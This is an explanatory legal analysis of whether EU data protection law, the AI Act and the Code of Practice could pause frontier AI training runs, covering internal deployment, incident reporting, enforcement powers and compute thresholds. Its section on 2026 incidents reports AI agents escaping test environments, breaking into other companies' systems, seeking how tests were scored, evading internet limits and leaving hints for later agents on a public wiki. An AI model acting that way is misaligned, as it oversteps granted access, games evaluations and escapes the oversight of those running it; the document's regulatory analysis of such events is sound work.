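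Whatever its purpose, the GDPR might give a determined authority grounds to halt almost any training run within its reach, because nearly every frontier model learns from text that contains personal data. When authorities weigh a company's interest against people's rights, the EDPB allows them to consider risks to individuals' physical safety, including from malicious use of the finished model. The Cologne court took a narrower view, setting aside later harms such as disinformation and manipulation because they were not yet sufficiently foreseeable and people could pursue them separately. An authority that wanted to stop a run for fear of superintelligence would have to persuade judges that such a harm was foreseeable and that stopping the run was a proportionate response to a breach of data protection law. The company could also avoid the dispute by changing its data.

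Suppose the company behind the example model trains on another continent, licenses 12 trillion tokens from publishers and generates the other 8 trillion with an earlier model. The licences deal with copyright but don't automatically satisfy the GDPR, because newspaper archives contain personal data about many living people and synthetic text can repeat personal data that the earlier model memorised. Suppose the company also removes this personal data. If it releases the model in the EU, it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary that mentions the licensed and synthetic data. On the simplest reading of the AI Act, Article 53 requires neither if the company releases the model only outside the EU or keeps it in-house.

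Data protection authorities would have little reason to intervene in this run, and the publishers have been paid. The run's training compute is still 6 × 10^25 FLOP, because the formula counts tokens whatever their source. If the model learns to break into computer systems from lawfully licensed programming manuals, neither the GDPR nor copyright law gives anyone a reason to stop the training.

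## Models used only inside the company that trained them

Suppose the company behind the example model never sells it or lets outsiders use it. Its engineers use the model to write code, run experiments and help train a successor. Data protection and copyright law may still cover the text the model learned from. The AI Act is the EU law that deals with the model's abilities, but lawmakers designed it around the sale of models.

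A law of this kind depends heavily on the sale, because the sale sets the date when duties begin and gives the authorities a product to inspect, and the threat of losing the market gives the company a reason to comply. Internal use may not have a clear first day. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. The one internal use he singles out as potentially concerning is AI research in which a model helps to design, train or improve its successors. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

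California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use. The AI Act does not clearly do so, and anyone arguing that it does must rely on its general definitions. Pistillo made this argument in a 2025 memorandum for Apollo Research and revised the analysis in May 2026 as a chapter of a legal commentary.

### Four routes into the Act

Pistillo's four routes all start from AI systems rather than the models inside them. The result of each route depends on where the company has staff. The example company is based on another continent. In the first case below it has an engineering office in Dublin, and in the second it has no staff in the EU.

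Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU. Under Article 3(11), this includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that builds a coding assistant on the example model and gives its Dublin engineers access seems to do this. Pistillo reads "supply" as making available, which doesn't require a second company, and the intended purpose can be internal work if that is what the provider intended. This route has the strongest textual support, because the Act itself mentions own use. Without the Dublin office, this route probably fails, though Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". That question would arise for a company whose engineers all work abroad but whose model runs in a rented Swedish data centre.

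The same article also covers providers that place systems on the market, which Pistillo interprets broadly. The Act requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity" but does not define that phrase, so he looks to other EU law. The Commission's Blue Guide to product rules takes commercial activity to mean providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation includes use in a trader's own business. On this reading, the company places its assistant on the market by giving it to its own staff in Dublin.

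Reading the AI Act's definition of market supply to include own use is a stretch, because the deforestation regulation mentions own use expressly and that definition does not. If own use already counted as placing a system on the market, lawmakers would hardly have needed to mention it separately in the definition of "putting into service". Even the broad reading would not cover a company with nobody in the EU, because it supplies nothing to anyone there.

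Under Article 2(1)(b), the Act applies to deployers based in the EU. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An Irish subsidiary whose engineers use the coding assistant would qualify. A company with no subsidiary or staff in the EU would have no deployer there.

The last route is Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used inside it. If the Dublin engineers never touch the model but colleagues abroad send them code it has written, Pistillo would count this as use of the output in the EU. Only this route could still bring the company without EU staff under the Act, for instance if it puts code written by the model into an app that it sells to Europeans. But it is doubtful that the successor model is itself an "output". The Act's examples are predictions,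 content, recommendations and decisions, while a successor comes out of a training run in which the first model only helped.

Even where the Act applies to a company's internal use of AI, it may impose few duties. The duties for AI systems depend on what the system is for, and an in-house coding assistant is neither prohibited nor on the high-risk list. Deployers' duties mostly concern high-risk systems and transparency. The duties that matter for a superintelligent model, such as reducing systemic risks and securing the weights, fall on providers of general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a) mentions those models only in connection with placing them on the market.

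### From the system to the model inside it

In his 2025 memorandum, Pistillo treated that wording as the first of three objections to covering internal use. If the Act covers a general-purpose model only once it is placed on the market, it never covers a model that stays in-house. In the 2026 version he lists only two objections and uses Recital 97 to address this problem. Under that recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

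This would cover most internal use, because a file of weights does nothing by itself. To write code or run experiments, the model needs an interface, chips and access to the company's software, and once it has these it is part of a system. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. If the Dublin engineers had a tool like this built on the example model, their company would have put a system into service in the EU, and the duties attached to the model would then apply.

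Pistillo also argues against reading the Act to exclude general-purpose models in internal use, because it would then apply to a company's weaker in-house systems but not to its most capable ones. He concedes that this result might be consistent with the rest of the Act, since other scholars have described the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems.

But Recital 97 also contains the main obstacle, an exclusion that applies "in any case" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Under the Commission's guidelines, which apply the same conditions in reverse, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect the rights of people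 in the EU. Pistillo cites this example to support a broad reading of market placement, but the conditions make the example narrower than that reading.

Whether the example model falls under the exclusion depends on what the company does with it. If the Dublin engineers use it to write code for a cloud service the company sells, and could manage without it, the company can argue that the model is not essential. That argument is weaker if the model scores a successor's attempts during reinforcement learning and the company plans to sell that successor, and it weakens further as the model takes over more of the research.

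If the company intends to keep the successor in-house as well, there is no product or service for third parties, and the exclusion fits almost perfectly. This argument for applying the Act is therefore weakest for a series of unreleased models that each help build the next, which is the kind of recursive self-improvement that critics of the Act fear most.

Neither part of the recital is binding, so a court could give the exclusion little weight. But it would then have to explain why it gave more weight to the preceding sentence, which is the main basis for arguing that the model is covered.

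### The exception for scientific research

A company could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed" and deployed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A developer that uses a model only for AI research might think the exemption applies.

Pistillo considers the exception narrow. The word "specifically" suggests a model made for scientific research, and "sole" rules out a model with other uses. Recital 25 adds that any other AI system remains subject to the Act even if someone uses it for research. The recital also distinguishes product-oriented research from scientific research. The Act defines neither term, so it is unclear which kind of research a company is doing when it uses one model to build the next.

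For guidance, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which similarly separates scientific research from product-oriented research. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. Pistillo takes two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose.

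Applied to AI, these tests would exempt small experiments that aim at understanding. Pistillo mentions "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, in order to study it. Another example is research into what computations a network performs. Work on using chips more efficiently for training would count as product-oriented, as would new reinforcement learning methods that fix weaknesses in a company's current systems. The example model looks product-oriented on both tests, since it took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its purpose is to help produce a more capable model.

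Neither test is reliable. Pistillo himself points out that scientific projects can be very large, as with the Large Hadron Collider, where one collaboration's paper on the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors. The GDPR's recitals describe scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in a product years later.

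The article refers to AI systems *or* AI models, and the word "or" may create another loophole. Suppose the company uses the example model to build a tool that does only scientific research. The model is general-purpose but the tool is not, and Pistillo leaves open whether it would be enough for one of them to qualify. Recital 109 is broader and would exempt people who merely use a model for scientific research, but he doubts that this helps, because a recital cannot override an article.

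The remaining objection to Pistillo's reading is Article 2(8), which excludes earlier development work. He thinks this is consistent with his reading because the exclusion ends when internal use begins. He concludes that internal use of a system, including one built on a general-purpose model, could make the Act apply unless the exception for scientific research does, though he still calls this an open question. His case is good for an in-house system used in the EU but, given the exclusion in Recital 97, weaker for the model inside it.

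Even if he is right, the duties would start only when the company begins to use the model, after pre-training. But a company that gives its staff early snapshots, as Anthropic did, might have duties while post-training continues. And because Recital 110 mentions the risk of models training other models, the company might have to assess what the example model could contribute to its successor before the successor's training run begins, even if nobody intends to sell the successor. A company with no staff or system in the EU would have no such duty.

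### Incidents during testing and training in 2026

In 2026, several models affected other organisations while their developers were still testing or training them. The best-known case began on 9 July, when OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, whereas early accounts said the models were looking for the answers.

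Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered the production systems of other organisations, and disclosed them on 30 July. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's account, reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work on its most capable models. The known effect outside the company was small, but the incident happened without any customer using the model in that run or any tester testing whether it would escape.

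These incidents support premise 2's claim about timing, because they show that a model can affect outsiders before its release. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The reported damage was limited, a human mistake gave the models a way out in Anthropic's cases, and the companies could end the runs once they knew what was happening. A much more capable system might be harder to detect or stop, but that conclusion needs other evidence. The incidents also don't all support a rule on training. Those disclosed in July involved tests, so a rule on how companies isolate their tests could have addressed them without requiring permission to train.

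### Which duties applied at the time

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its result. The results listed in DLA Piper (2025) include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models does not clearly fit any of these categories, though it might count as a breach of fundamental rights if, for example, the intruder obtained personal data.

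The answer may also differ between models in the same incident. The Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and its internal research model. If Sol was already on the EU market, Article 55 applied to it and, on the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle, would also cover later testing inside the company. OpenAI's duties for the internal model depend on whether an argument like Pistillo's succeeds.

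Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If only the internal model had been involved, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the July disclosures before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed an incident report about an earlier case in Europe. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that four security experts counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

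OpenAI filed no formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Hardwareluxx reports that many experts think it does not, because the Act generally excludes testing before a model reaches the market. This exclusion does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as tests that someone plans to run outside the laboratory, and that definition does not fit an escape well.

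A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. This reading could give the Commission grounds to act after an escape, even if the model was never for sale. But it does much less to prevent an escape, because if the Act applies only once the market is affected, the company has no duty under the Act to contain the model until containment has already failed. Premise 3 of the argument describes this problem.

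The September incident is even harder to fit into the Act. If the run was further training of a model already on the EU market, the Commission's lifecycle approach would cover it. If the run was training a new model that OpenAI planned to sell in the EU, the duties might apply on the Commission's reading of the Act, but Article 2(8) suggests they don't. If OpenAI meant to keep the model for its own research, the run came before any internal use, so it would probably fall outside the Act even on Pistillo's reading. In all three cases, a few queries to a chatbot don't look like a serious incident under Article 3(49), so OpenAI may have had no duty to report what happened.

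## The EU Code of Practice and the AI Office's first enforcement

Article 55 of the AI Act gives few details of how providers of systemic-risk models should assess and reduce risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies them. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which is only for providers of systemic-risk models, contains the closest thing in the EU's rules to a condition for continuing a training run.

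### A voluntary code with some legal weight

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission describes it as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Under Article 55, a provider can rely on a code of practice for this until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. A provider that doesn't follow the Code has to show compliance by other means, and the Commission decides whether those are adequate. In August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, confirmed that the Code is adequate.

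Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies with the AI Act, but not its legal duties. The Commission can't fine a signatory just for ignoring one of the Code's measures. It would have to find a breach of the Act. Ignoring the measure would still be useful evidence, because the Commission has already accepted that measure as a way of meeting the duty. Companies have a financial reason to sign, since the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

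According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories on the Commission's list include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

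### Who decides whether development continues

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will judge and manage risks. Under Measure 1.2, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it then assesses risks continuously over the model's lifecycle, including before release. During training it can do this with fairly light tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that it chooses itself. These can depend on time, training compute or the stage of development. The company behind the example model might test after every 10^25 FLOP, or about every 12 days in a steady ten-week run. It must complete a full assessment before release, and may need one earlier if the light tests raise concerns.

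The company also defines how much risk is too much. Under Measure 4.1, it sets risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached yet, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model. It must do this for four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Future of Life Institute's text lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among the possible causes, so signatories have to consider recursive self-improvement.

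Measure 4.2 applies these judgments to training. Signatories "will only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. A company that followed this literally would stop a training run once a test put the model in a risk tier the company had defined as unacceptable.

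The specific steps in Measure 4.2 are milder. They include keeping the model off the market or withdrawing it, adding safeguards, and assessing the risks again, but not stopping a training run. A company might therefore argue that it could keep training while it improved its security, although the words "prior to proceeding" suggest a pause.

In either case the company decides whether to proceed. It sets the tiers, chooses the trigger points and interprets the results. Outside evaluators can test the model, but the company selects them and must explain why if it uses none. The Framework must describe whether governments have any say in the decision, and a company can answer that they have none.

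This arrangement has some advantages, because the company's engineers know the model best and can react within hours, while an outside authority would first have to learn what they know. But the engineers work for a company that may have spent hundreds of millions on the run and has competitors close behind. To offset this, the Code requires a senior manager who is not responsible for research or products to oversee risk management, though that manager still works for the same company.

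### What the AI Office sees, and when

The AI Office sees the results of these decisions in several documents, most of which arrive after the main training run.

| Document | Main content | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Risk tiers, trigger points, and forecasts of when models will reach the next tier | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
| Records of tests | Methods and results | On request |
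| Model Report | Test results, reasons for proceeding, uses of the model and development plans | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company first sends an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Material changes to the model or its risks | Within five business days of final approval, and at least every six months for the company's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions |
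| Serious incident report | What happened and how the model was involved | Between 2 and 15 days after the company learns of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |

A company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission under Article 52. Suppose the company behind the example model has no Framework yet and gives notice two weeks before training begins. The Framework is then due two weeks into the run, and the AI Office should have it by the end of the third week. If the company spends four months on post-training and testing after the ten-week run, the Model Report may arrive more than five months after the Framework. In between, the AI Office can ask questions, but no progress report on the run is scheduled.

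Model Reports may contain more information about the next training run. Under Measure 7.1, a company describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, it describes in general terms how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with other AI models' help, and how future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies. If the company sells the example model and uses it to score a successor's attempts during reinforcement learning, the AI Office should learn this from the report. It might learn of the successor before training starts.

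The plans can be vague, however. The company doesn't have to give a start date or a compute budget, and the Code treats information about future development as subject to change. The company also doesn't have to write a Model Report for a model it never releases, though that model might appear in the report on a released model if the company used it to build the released one.

The incident rules are stricter about time, giving a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code's examples of such a breach are cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. These examples fit the break-ins of July 2026 much better than the Act's list of serious incidents does. But the Code adopts the Act's definition of a serious incident, so a company can still dispute whether a break-in counts.

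### Could the Commission halt a training run?

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Even now, its first tool of choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

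Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. A request could reveal that a training run is under way but cannot halt it, so the company can keep training while it prepares its reply.

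If the documents don't settle the matter, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the weights, the source code, and the same access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging so that the provider can't watch the tests. An evaluation doesn't stop training either, though one done partway through a run could produce the evidence for a stronger measure. The provider might refuse access, arguing that an unfinished model is still outside the Act, which would reopen the dispute over Articles 2(8) and 3(63).

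Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The last three measures concern the model's availability on the market, so after a recall the company still has the weights and can use them to train a successor. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen also describes the remedy in terms of the market. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

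The power to require risk reduction is more promising, because Article 93 does not list the measures it can include. The Commission can use it when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Suppose a company is giving a model already on the EU market another six months of reinforcement learning, and an evaluation shows that the model is learning to evade monitoring. The Commission could argue that only a pause in training would reduce the risk enough. The Commission's lifecycle approach would support this argument, because it treats the improved version as the same model. The argument would be much weaker for a new model's first training run, because the company could rely on Article 2(8), and the Commission would first have to evaluate a model that may not yet be covered.

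The European Commission may also be able to act faster. Its regulation allows it to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if the matter is both urgent, for example because of a risk of serious damage to health, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The regulation lists keeping a model off the market as one such measure but allows others. The Commission might therefore try to order a pause in training, but the company could reply that procedural rules cannot give the Commission a power that the Act withholds.

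Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models that breaks the Act, gives misleading answers, denies access for an evaluation, or refuses a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% maximum cited in some press reports applies to prohibited practices such as social scoring.

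A fine punishes a provider but does not itself stop a training run. The Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, so the provider could finish much of a ten-week run before a fine became possible. The threat of a fine might still persuade it to pause. Data protection authorities have a more direct power, because the GDPR expressly lets them restrict the processing of personal data, while the AI Act has no comparable wording for training runs.

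### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within the month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests.

On 1 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the requests to more than 30 companies covered copyright and the safety and security of models (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24. "More than 30" is therefore the approximate total for both groups. These statements resolve most of the conflict between two other accounts. Arab 48 describes all the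 companies' replies as concerning safety and security, while a law firm's article on Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone and says the safety questions went to a separate group.

The copyright requests went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq. The safety requests asked how companies protect their models, use outside evaluators, and monitor models after release. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations. None of these reported topics concerns whether a training run should go ahead.

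OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. By mid-October the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered about their summer incidents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In early November it sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, and which models were involved. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

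The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not fined either company.

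The sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also describe a possible legal basis. They acknowledge the Act's exemptions for research but suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment *during* internal research. This would test whether Article 55 binds a company before release, and the EU's courts might have to settle the question.

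### Staff and speed

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published days before the powers took effect, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen gave a slightly different count, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety. If the 36 divided their time equally among the roughly 10 companies that received safety questions, each company would have fewer than four people checking it.

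The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had asked for many more staff. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. They thought that the Commission paid too little and hired too slowly to compete for specialists, and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind despite having no law to enforce. They also warned that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. The think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

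The speed of enforcement is a related problem. If the company behind the example model had begun its ten-week run on 2 August 2026, the day the powers took effect, it would have finished on 11 October. The Commission's follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic came about four weeks after that date and concerned incidents the companies had disclosed in July.

The European Commission replies that by August it had already spent a year receiving information from providers and discussing their risk assessments with them, and that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen maintains that the EU has the tools it needs, and told ECO that information requests are always the first step and that investigations can follow.

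The critics have the better case on staffing, since the AI Office has far fewer staff than the Code's own drafters considered necessary. The Commission's year of talks probably helped it ask better questions, but it still learned of some incidents from the press. Another reason for this, according to Virkkunen, is that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. More staff could read reports and test models faster, but they couldn't get information from a developer that the developer doesn't have.

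## The threshold of 10^25 operations

In practice, the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP determines which models the AI Office supervises most closely. Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and the threshold is a proxy for that. Any law that applies before or during training needs some proxy, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Why lawmakers count compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the most suitable measure now available for identifying models that deserve regulators' attention. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training and calculate it with little effort before release. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold spares small companies and universities. A cloud company that rents out the chips could also confirm the figure without seeing how the model works.

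A compute threshold is useful only if compute is connected with capability. The evidence for this connection comes from scaling laws, the finding that language models trained with more compute make smaller errors when they predict the next token. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a chart by the research institute Epoch AI that shows this trend across 231 language models. Smaller errors tend to go with better skills overall, but Erben and colleagues warn that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. From the example model's 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a regulator could infer that the model will probably be strong in general, but not that it will be good at breaking into computer systems.

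Heim and Koessler also consider the measure fairly hard to circumvent. If a company keeps the same design and training method but cuts compute to stay under the threshold, it gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

Heim and Koessler recommend the threshold only as a first filter. In their view, a company that crosses it should have to notify the authorities and examine its model, and the results should determine which precautions the model needs. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly supports thresholds despite their faults, because they are an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

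Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, took the opposite view in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons was that a count of training compute doesn't capture how much more capable a model can become with extra compute at the time of use. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant problems but had not accurately described how existing rules use thresholds.

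The dispute is partly about the threshold's purpose. Hooker's objection is strongest against a law that bases a company's obligations on the threshold alone, and weaker against one that uses it only to trigger an inquiry. But even a first filter has to catch the right models. Heim and Koessler thought efficiency gains might weaken the link between compute and risk gradually rather than abruptly, and developments since 2024 have tested that view.

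### Above the line and below it

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission therefore expects the required level to rise over time, although the threshold for it is a fixed number of operations.

When a company argues that its model is an exception, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the systemic-risk class once the company learns of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

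*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets Article 51 as requiring a model both to be highly capable and to present a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it, which includes a significant impact on the EU market. On this interpretation, a company could argue that its model is highly capable but does not meet the definition of systemic risk. The Commission leaves limited room for this argument because it does not take safeguards into account.

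Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Recital 111 of the EU AI Act include the quality or size of the training data and the number of users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and its usual test for that is whether a model can generate language, images or video.

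Designation works poorly during training. A company that doesn't expect to cross the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission may not know about the training run. The number of users, one of the criteria for designation, can't be counted until people are using the model. The company's duties as a systemic-risk provider begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation.

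### What the Commission counts

The formula C = 6ND gives the compute for one model's pass through its training data. The legal total is broader because the Commission generally wants providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Compute that counts | Compute that need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the weights | Tests that do not improve the model |
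| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the company discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the company merges into this one or starts from | Training a larger model whose outputs this one learns from |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that help only through what people learn from them |

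If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Every operation counts equally regardless of its numerical precision, so a company can't lower its total by switching to lower precision.

The exception for experiments covers a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports, based on press coverage, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs or serving users. If two companies trained equally large models but one did ten times as much research beforehand, their totals under the Act would be the same.

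This exception also depends on people doing the learning. Suppose the example model runs the experiments itself, discovers a better architecture and uses it to build a successor with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a law should cover such a successor because a covered model made it possible, and what should happen if people also contributed to the discovery. Under the Commission's general rule, at least the compute for the experiments should probably count, since no human learned from them first. The Commission's guidelines do not address this case, even though it is an early form of recursive self-improvement.

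### The one-third rule for modified models

A company that modifies a model it has downloaded or licensed from another company can become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For the example model, a third is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train all 500 billion active parameters on another 6.7 trillion tokens. A company that exceeds this takes on all the duties that apply to providers of systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission.

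If the modifier of a systemic-risk model doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier of the example model would then reach the limit with one-sixth of the compute otherwise needed.

The Commission set the test in proportion to the original model's compute because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. It admits that few modifications currently meet the test. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, or less than 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the example model. A company could teach the model to attack computer networks with that much compute, which is only 3% of the amount that would make the company a provider. Because the test is only indicative,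 the Commission could still decide that such a modification changed the model significantly, but it would first have to learn of the modification.

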